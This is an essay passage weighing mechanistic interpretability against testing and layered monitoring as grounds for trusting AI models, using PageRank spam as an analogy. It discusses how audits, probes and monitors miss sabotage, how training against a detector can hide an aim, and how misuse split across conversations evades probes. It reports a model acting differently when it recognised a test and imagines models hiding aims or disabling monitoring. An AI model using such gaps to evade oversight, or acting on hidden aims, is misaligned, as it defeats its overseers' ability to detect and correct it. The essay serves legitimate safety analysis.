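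An audit can prove that a model has a hidden aim by finding it, but an audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has none. Suppose, for illustration, that one advanced model in ten has a harmful hidden aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much a clean result should reassure the developer.

| Share of hidden aims that the audit finds | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
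|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A developer would also have to know which row applies. Researchers can measure an audit's success only on models with known faults, usually ones they planted. An aim that arose by accident in a more capable model might be much harder to find.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could in principle run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden there. But the discarded part may be useful, and their description of what remains may be incomplete. Sparse autoencoders are still too inaccurate for researchers to try this.

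Nanda thinks no other method will provide a guarantee either, and compares the demand for one to asking for proof that a person will never betray you. Nanda would instead combine imperfect methods. A linear probe takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every conversation. When the probe flags one, the developer can follow up with a slower check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the first one's written reasoning.

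How much this helps depends on how the monitors are arranged. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, independently of each other. If both check everything and either can raise the alarm, 1% of attempts get through. If the second monitor checks only what the first flags, 19% get through, because a miss by either is enough. The second arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, so a developer who uses it should set the probe to be oversensitive.

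Interpretability adds most to such a system if it catches attempts that the other methods miss. Two monitors that miss the same 10% of sabotage attempts catch no more than one would. A probe measures the model's internal activity, so it may catch an attempt that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning. Nanda still thinks the field is worth investing in, but now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal" rather than a low chance that it will be an enormous success.

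### Models as complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which argues that tracing behaviour to particular neurons and circuits is the wrong way to study a large model. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Large AI models are also complex systems, with a vast number of weakly connected parts, and the important patterns may be visible only at a higher level.

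They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while the explanation takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is around a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, where a safety failure is most likely.

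Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Another technique highlights the regions of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the highlighted regions barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers.

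This is a strong case against expecting a short and complete explanation, but a weaker one against Christiano's plan, in which a program uses the explanation and nobody has to be able to read it. The difficulty in that plan is finding an explanation at all. Christiano hopes an automatic search can explain a network about as easily as training produced it. This would avoid the problem of human memory, but the centre has not yet managed it for a network of 432 parameters.

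Hendrycks and Hiscott favour looking inside models through representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in much the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott made their claim that interpretability has had almost no practical returns before that experiment. Google DeepMind has since moved part of the way towards their position.

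None of these difficulties ever applied to PageRank, whose complete explanation fits on one line.

### Trust without explanations

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, using examples of things people trust but cannot explain. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients learn to rely on a pacemaker after checking their own pulse for a while.

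In Shen's account, trusting an AI system means expecting it to fulfil a contract, which is a stated requirement about its behaviour on certain tasks and inputs. Anyone who can run the model at will can gather evidence about whether it does so, even without seeing inside it. For complicated systems, looking inside is not enough, because people make mistakes when they reason from a mechanism to its behaviour. Programmers who have read every line of their code still test it, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of how it works.

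Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises a related argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. People want interpretable systems mainly because they want fair and reliable ones, and there may be other ways to get those. Explaining what caused an output also does not justify it. Someone who asks a colleague to justify an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired. Similarly, the PageRank equation explains exactly why a link farm's target page outranks an honest page, but gives searchers no reason to prefer the target page.

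Shen's argument works best where testers can reproduce the conditions that matter, as with a pacemaker, which behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, behaved differently when it recognised a test, and no tester can safely stage a real opportunity to take over a company's computers. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability may need less data and may help where people can't state the contract precisely.

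PageRank also illustrates the limits of testing. Brin and Page could have tested the method thoroughly on the web of 1998 and still learned little about how it would perform on the web of 2004, when links had commercial value.

### The argument from PageRank

The case against relying on interpretability alone has five steps:

1. Anyone could read and check everything that PageRank computes.
2. People gamed PageRank anyway, for profit and for many years.
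3. Knowing everything a system computes therefore does not ensure that it resists misuse.
4. Interpretability, if it succeeded completely, would let people know everything an AI model computes.
5. Interpretability therefore does not ensure that an AI model resists misuse.

The third step follows from the first two because one counterexample refutes a general rule. The last step needs a little more support, since someone could accept that PageRank breaks the rule and still hold that AI models are an exception. The linear classifier largely rebuts that objection, because it is a trained model that people understand fully and can still attack easily.

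Knowing the best attack on a rule does not stop the attack. A defender of interpretability might reply that nobody really understood PageRank in 1998, because understanding a rule should include knowing how it behaves under attack. But its designers had already warned that people would create pages to manipulate it, and by 2005 Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina could calculate the best link farm exactly, yet farms still worked on the standard equation. The owner of a linear classifier is in the same position. Stopping the attack requires changing the system, and there may be no good change available.

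The argument therefore rules out a guarantee, but the same history contains good evidence that understanding an algorithm helps people design further defences. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed spam mass from their analysis of link farms, and the theorems on fake identities explain why a ranking needs trusted starting points. Google's engineers were able to find and replace the signal that content farms exploited because they knew how they had built it.

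### Where AI models differ from PageRank

PageRank spam is a good comparison for jailbreaks, because in both cases an outsider controls some of the system's inputs. It is a poor comparison for a deceptive model, where the danger is in the model's own computation. Studying PageRank's equation could not have revealed a spammer's plans. If a model plans to deceive its developers, the plan has to be somewhere in its internal activity or in the notes it writes, so interpretability researchers can look for it there.

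PageRank also had no goals to discover. A trained model may have learned aims that its developers never chose. In Anthropic's auditing game, teams with access to a model's internals and training data found an aim that researchers had planted. The centre's explanations would not reveal aims so directly. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. The estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in those games, because it had captured whatever makes trying effective, but it would never report that the program was not trying.

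For a model that might attempt a takeover, Christiano suggests estimating how likely an investigator would be to find something badly wrong. The estimate should jump when the attempt begins, unless the model could succeed without investigators noticing. Christiano concedes that this exception makes the method "far from bulletproof."

The comparison with spam becomes closer again if developers train a model against a detector, because the detector's score becomes a target, as PageRank's did. Training might improve the score by removing the bad aim, or by leaving the aim in place and changing only the internal activity that the detector reads. The centre's plan depends on explanations accurate enough to stay reliable under such training, and nobody has yet tested such an explanation on a large model.

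Spam was common, and search engines could usually correct it. Google lost little by discovering J.C. Penney's links months late. Some AI failures may be too rare to show up in tests and too serious to correct afterwards. If a model fails once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Over a billion tasks, the model will fail about 1,000 times. If one of those failures let the model escape human control, people might be unable to retrain it.

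This makes the PageRank record less encouraging, because understanding the algorithm helped mostly with repair, and it makes a method that works in advance more valuable. Amodei thinks the unique value of interpretability is that it could let people predict what a model would do in situations they cannot test, much as opening a watch that still keeps time may reveal a part that is about to fail. But many AI failures are as correctable as spam. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can usually block it, and the break-ins of 2026 led to investigations.

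AI developers have two advantages that PageRank's designers lacked. They can keep their detectors private, so attackers cannot calculate the best attack the way spammers could from PageRank's equation. Secrecy gives only partial protection, since people have gamed hidden rules too. Developers can also change a model in far more ways by retraining it than PageRank's designers could by adjusting the damping factor. A company that publishes its model's parameters loses much of both advantages, because outsiders can study the model at leisure and keep using the old version after the company corrects it.

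### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

People who call an AI model trustworthy may mean that it has acceptable aims, that hostile users cannot misuse it, or that it serves a sound objective. A model can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

Interpretability is most useful for learning a model's aims. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is honest or waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, but the two kinds of model should differ internally. Someone still has to decide which differences matter. One reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment is primarily a relation between the model, the people it serves and the situation, rather than a property of the model. Similarly, a complete list of an employee's thoughts would not settle whether the employee did what a manager wanted, because that may depend on the purpose behind the request, whether the manager was mistaken,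 and who else was affected.

The objection is right about difficult cases, where people would disagree even with full information, but it matters less in clear ones. Nearly everyone would object to a model that secretly planned to disable its own monitoring, and finding such a plan would be useful even without a general theory of what people want.

Interpretability offers partial protection against hostile users. Nanda and colleagues found that a jailbroken model often still represents a request as harmful, although this no longer leads it to refuse. A probe can detect that representation and flag the request. In the interview, Nanda warned that the published success rates are weak evidence of how well such probes would withstand real attacks, because few people had yet had the chance to try to defeat them. TrustRank's designers likewise tested it before spammers had any reason to attack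 it.

Probes may be unable to detect some misuse. A criminal could divide a harmful project into ordinary programming tasks and give each to a model in a separate conversation. A probe would find nothing harmful because no single request is harmful, just as a bought link looks the same as a sincere one on a map of the web. A developer would have to look outside the model for evidence of the person's purpose, for example by comparing requests across accounts. Amodei treats misuse as a separate problem for a similar reason. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins its discussion of misuse by supposing that models already do what people want, then considers what destructive people would want from them.

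A model can also have no hidden aims, resist every attacker and still serve a bad objective. Interpretability can reveal that a model has learned the wrong proxy. Shen cites an image classifier that recognised pictures labelled "chocolate sauce" by the spoons in them. An engineer who discovers this knows the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon, and can look for better training pictures. But this works only because the engineer already knows the label was meant to refer to the sauce.

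Interpretability alone cannot show whether a model's objective is a good one. PageRank computed what its designers had specified even when the links came from link farms. Similarly, a company might train an assistant to keep people talking for as long as possible, and get a model that pursues that goal without concealing anything. An auditor who understood the model perfectly could confirm that it had learned what the company intended, but would have to look beyond the model to judge whether the company should have chosen that goal.
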